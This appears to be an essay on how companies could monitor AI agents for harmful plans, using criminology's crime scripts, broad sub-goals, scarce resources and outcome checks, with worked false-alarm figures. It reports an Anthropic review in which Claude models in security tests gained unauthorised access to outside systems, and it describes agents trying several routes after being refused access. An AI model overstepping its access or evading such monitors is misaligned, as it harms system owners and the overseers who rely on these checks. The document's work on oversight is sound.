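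Companies that run AI agents have the same problem. For example, Guru and colleagues' study of malicious users covered accounts that Anthropic had already banned. A company could have people read a random sample of all logs, flagged or not, but this works badly for rare offences. If one job in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including a harmful one.

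### Matching on broader sub-goals

One way to prepare for unfamiliar plans is to describe sub-goals broadly enough to cover new offences. For instance, "obtains money in another person's name" covers the email payment fraud, card fraud and the cheque fraud in Montreal. A monitor using this sub-goal might have detected the cheque fraud without a script for it.

Broad descriptions also fit honest work. Ekblom and Gill list features that are common in crime, including stealth, deceit, conflict and trust between partners, and conclude that they are rarely unique to it. Planning a surprise party, for example, also requires stealth. Cornish warned that grouping crimes by one or two features, often on the basis of "armchair speculation", can put unrelated crimes together and hide important differences.

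Broadening a sub-goal can make it much weaker evidence of a harmful plan, as a made-up example shows. Suppose every payment fraud involves writing a payment request in another person's name, and one honest job in 500 does too. The likelihood ratio is then 500. If the designer broadens the sub-goal to "writes a message for somebody else", which occurs in one honest job in five, the ratio falls to 5. Matching the original sign would then take four independent signs of that strength, since 5³ = 125 and 5⁴ = 625.

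Cornish thought it might eventually be useful to generalise about scenes that many crimes share, such as stealing a car or breaking into a building. A monitor could similarly use one description of "obtains somebody else's password" in every script that needs it, without making the scripts vague. This would help most with new offences that combine older ones, because their individual scenes are already familiar.

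### Watching scarce resources

A monitor can also watch for things that many different plans need. Cornish lists services that crimes share, including buyers for stolen goods, money laundering, secure premises, documents and recruits. For AI agents, the equivalents might be control of a payment account, other people's passwords or an unexpected connection to the internet. A new plan may well need one of these, even if nobody can guess the rest of it.

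The resource has to be one that holds offenders back, and it is easy to misjudge which one does. In *Counterfeiting credit cards*, Mativat and Tremblay (1997) examined a wave of counterfeit card fraud in Montreal between 1992 and 1994. Fraudsters who used stolen cards did not systematically switch to counterfeits, even though compact machines for encoding and embossing cards had come onto the market. The difference in profit was too small, and those who did want to produce fully counterfeit cards mostly lacked the right connections. Someone monitoring only machine sales would have been watching the wrong resource. Connections are harder to monitor, and a lack of them may become less of an obstacle if agents can find and hire the necessary people.

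Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of the number of false alarms. It concerns security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had access. A fourth incident was in transcripts that the search for relevant ones had missed.

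Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The first stage therefore flagged 2.3 million transcripts for each incident.

That was practical because a model read the flagged transcripts and the search interrupted nobody's work. If a company instead paused 1.9% of its users' jobs, it would hold up 19,000 in every million. Finding the four known incidents again is also a limited test of recall, because nobody knows how many others the search may have missed. As the earlier oversight shows, this kind of search also depends on the company knowing which of its agents have access to the resource.

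### Judging the state an agent is producing

A monitor could also focus less on an agent's actions and more on the outcome, checking who now controls the money, data or system and whether the owner agreed.

The outcome of the cheque fraud was that somebody had drawn thousands of dollars using a card without its owner's knowledge. In the cases Anthropic reported in October, a server had run commands without its owner's permission. The monitor can detect that something is wrong in either case without a theory about the agent's motive. Outcomes are therefore the most promising basis for detecting harms with no criminal precedent, and they are also useful when only the method is new.

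The rule's weak point is permission, which the log often does not record. Agents that do bookkeeping or customer service routinely handle other people's money and data. Suppose one job in 20 changes something that belongs to someone other than the user, so that a monitor has 50,000 jobs to check in every million. If it could automatically confirm permission from the company's records in 99% of these, 500 would remain for people to review. With poor records, too many would remain for the rule to be usable.

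A monitor that judges outcomes may also act too late, since the clearest evidence of theft is that the money is gone. To act earlier, it has to predict the outcome, which again depends on what the user or agent is trying to achieve.

Repeated attempts can reveal an agent's goal, however. Ekblom and Gill describe people as comparing their present situation with the one they want and acting to close the gap, like a burglar who keeps kicking a door until the lock gives way. If an agent is refused access to a set of records and tries three other routes to them, a monitor can infer that it is trying to get the records before it succeeds. Honest agents also persist, so repeated attempts are a better reason to ask the owner for permission than to stop the job.

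### Scripts of crimes nobody has committed

The remaining option is to write the missing scripts in advance, as potential scripts like the one from Cisco Talos. These could fill some of the gaps that selection leaves, because they don't require a known crime, as performed scripts do, or an offender already considering a crime, as planned scripts do. For example, when the Canadian bank extended its guarantee, an employee could have asked what a thief with a stolen card and a stolen cheque would do next.

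Cornish warned that imagined crimes lack the improvisation and mistakes that researchers find in actual cases. Ekblom and Gill also prefer evidence, but accept that an analyst may have to fill gaps by imagining the offender's position. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a more active version of this, in which specialists play criminals who use AI systems, partly to discover new methods of attack.

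Language models could write potential scripts in large numbers, but no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for a monitor. The closest examples have other purposes. *PRISON* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn film plots into crime scenarios with new names, identities and locations, to test how models behave in them. Film plots would suit a monitor poorly, because films tend to skip the dull preparation that is most important for a monitor to detect. Kim and colleagues' detector infers a scammer's intentions, but it learned them from recorded calls, and therefore from performed scripts. Borrion and colleagues say research is under way on prompting language models with their principles.

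Scripts generated by a language model could resemble the plans that agents will attempt, because an offender may ask a similar model for a plan. But the scripts might also be redundant, because a monitor that is also a language model may already be able to produce those plans without them.

Each script also produces false alarms. Suppose a company has a model write 500 scripts, and each wrongly matches one honest job in 10,000. If the matches do not overlap, the monitor will flag 5% of honest jobs. For the monitor to flag only one honest job in 1,000, each script could wrongly match only one in 500,000.

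The company can measure these matches on its ordinary logs and discard the scripts that produce the most of them. Recall is much harder to measure, since there are no real cases. Specialists could stage some, preferably without having seen the scripts, but they could stage only what they can imagine. The company would also have to keep the collection secret, because a list of workable crimes that nobody has tried would also help offenders.
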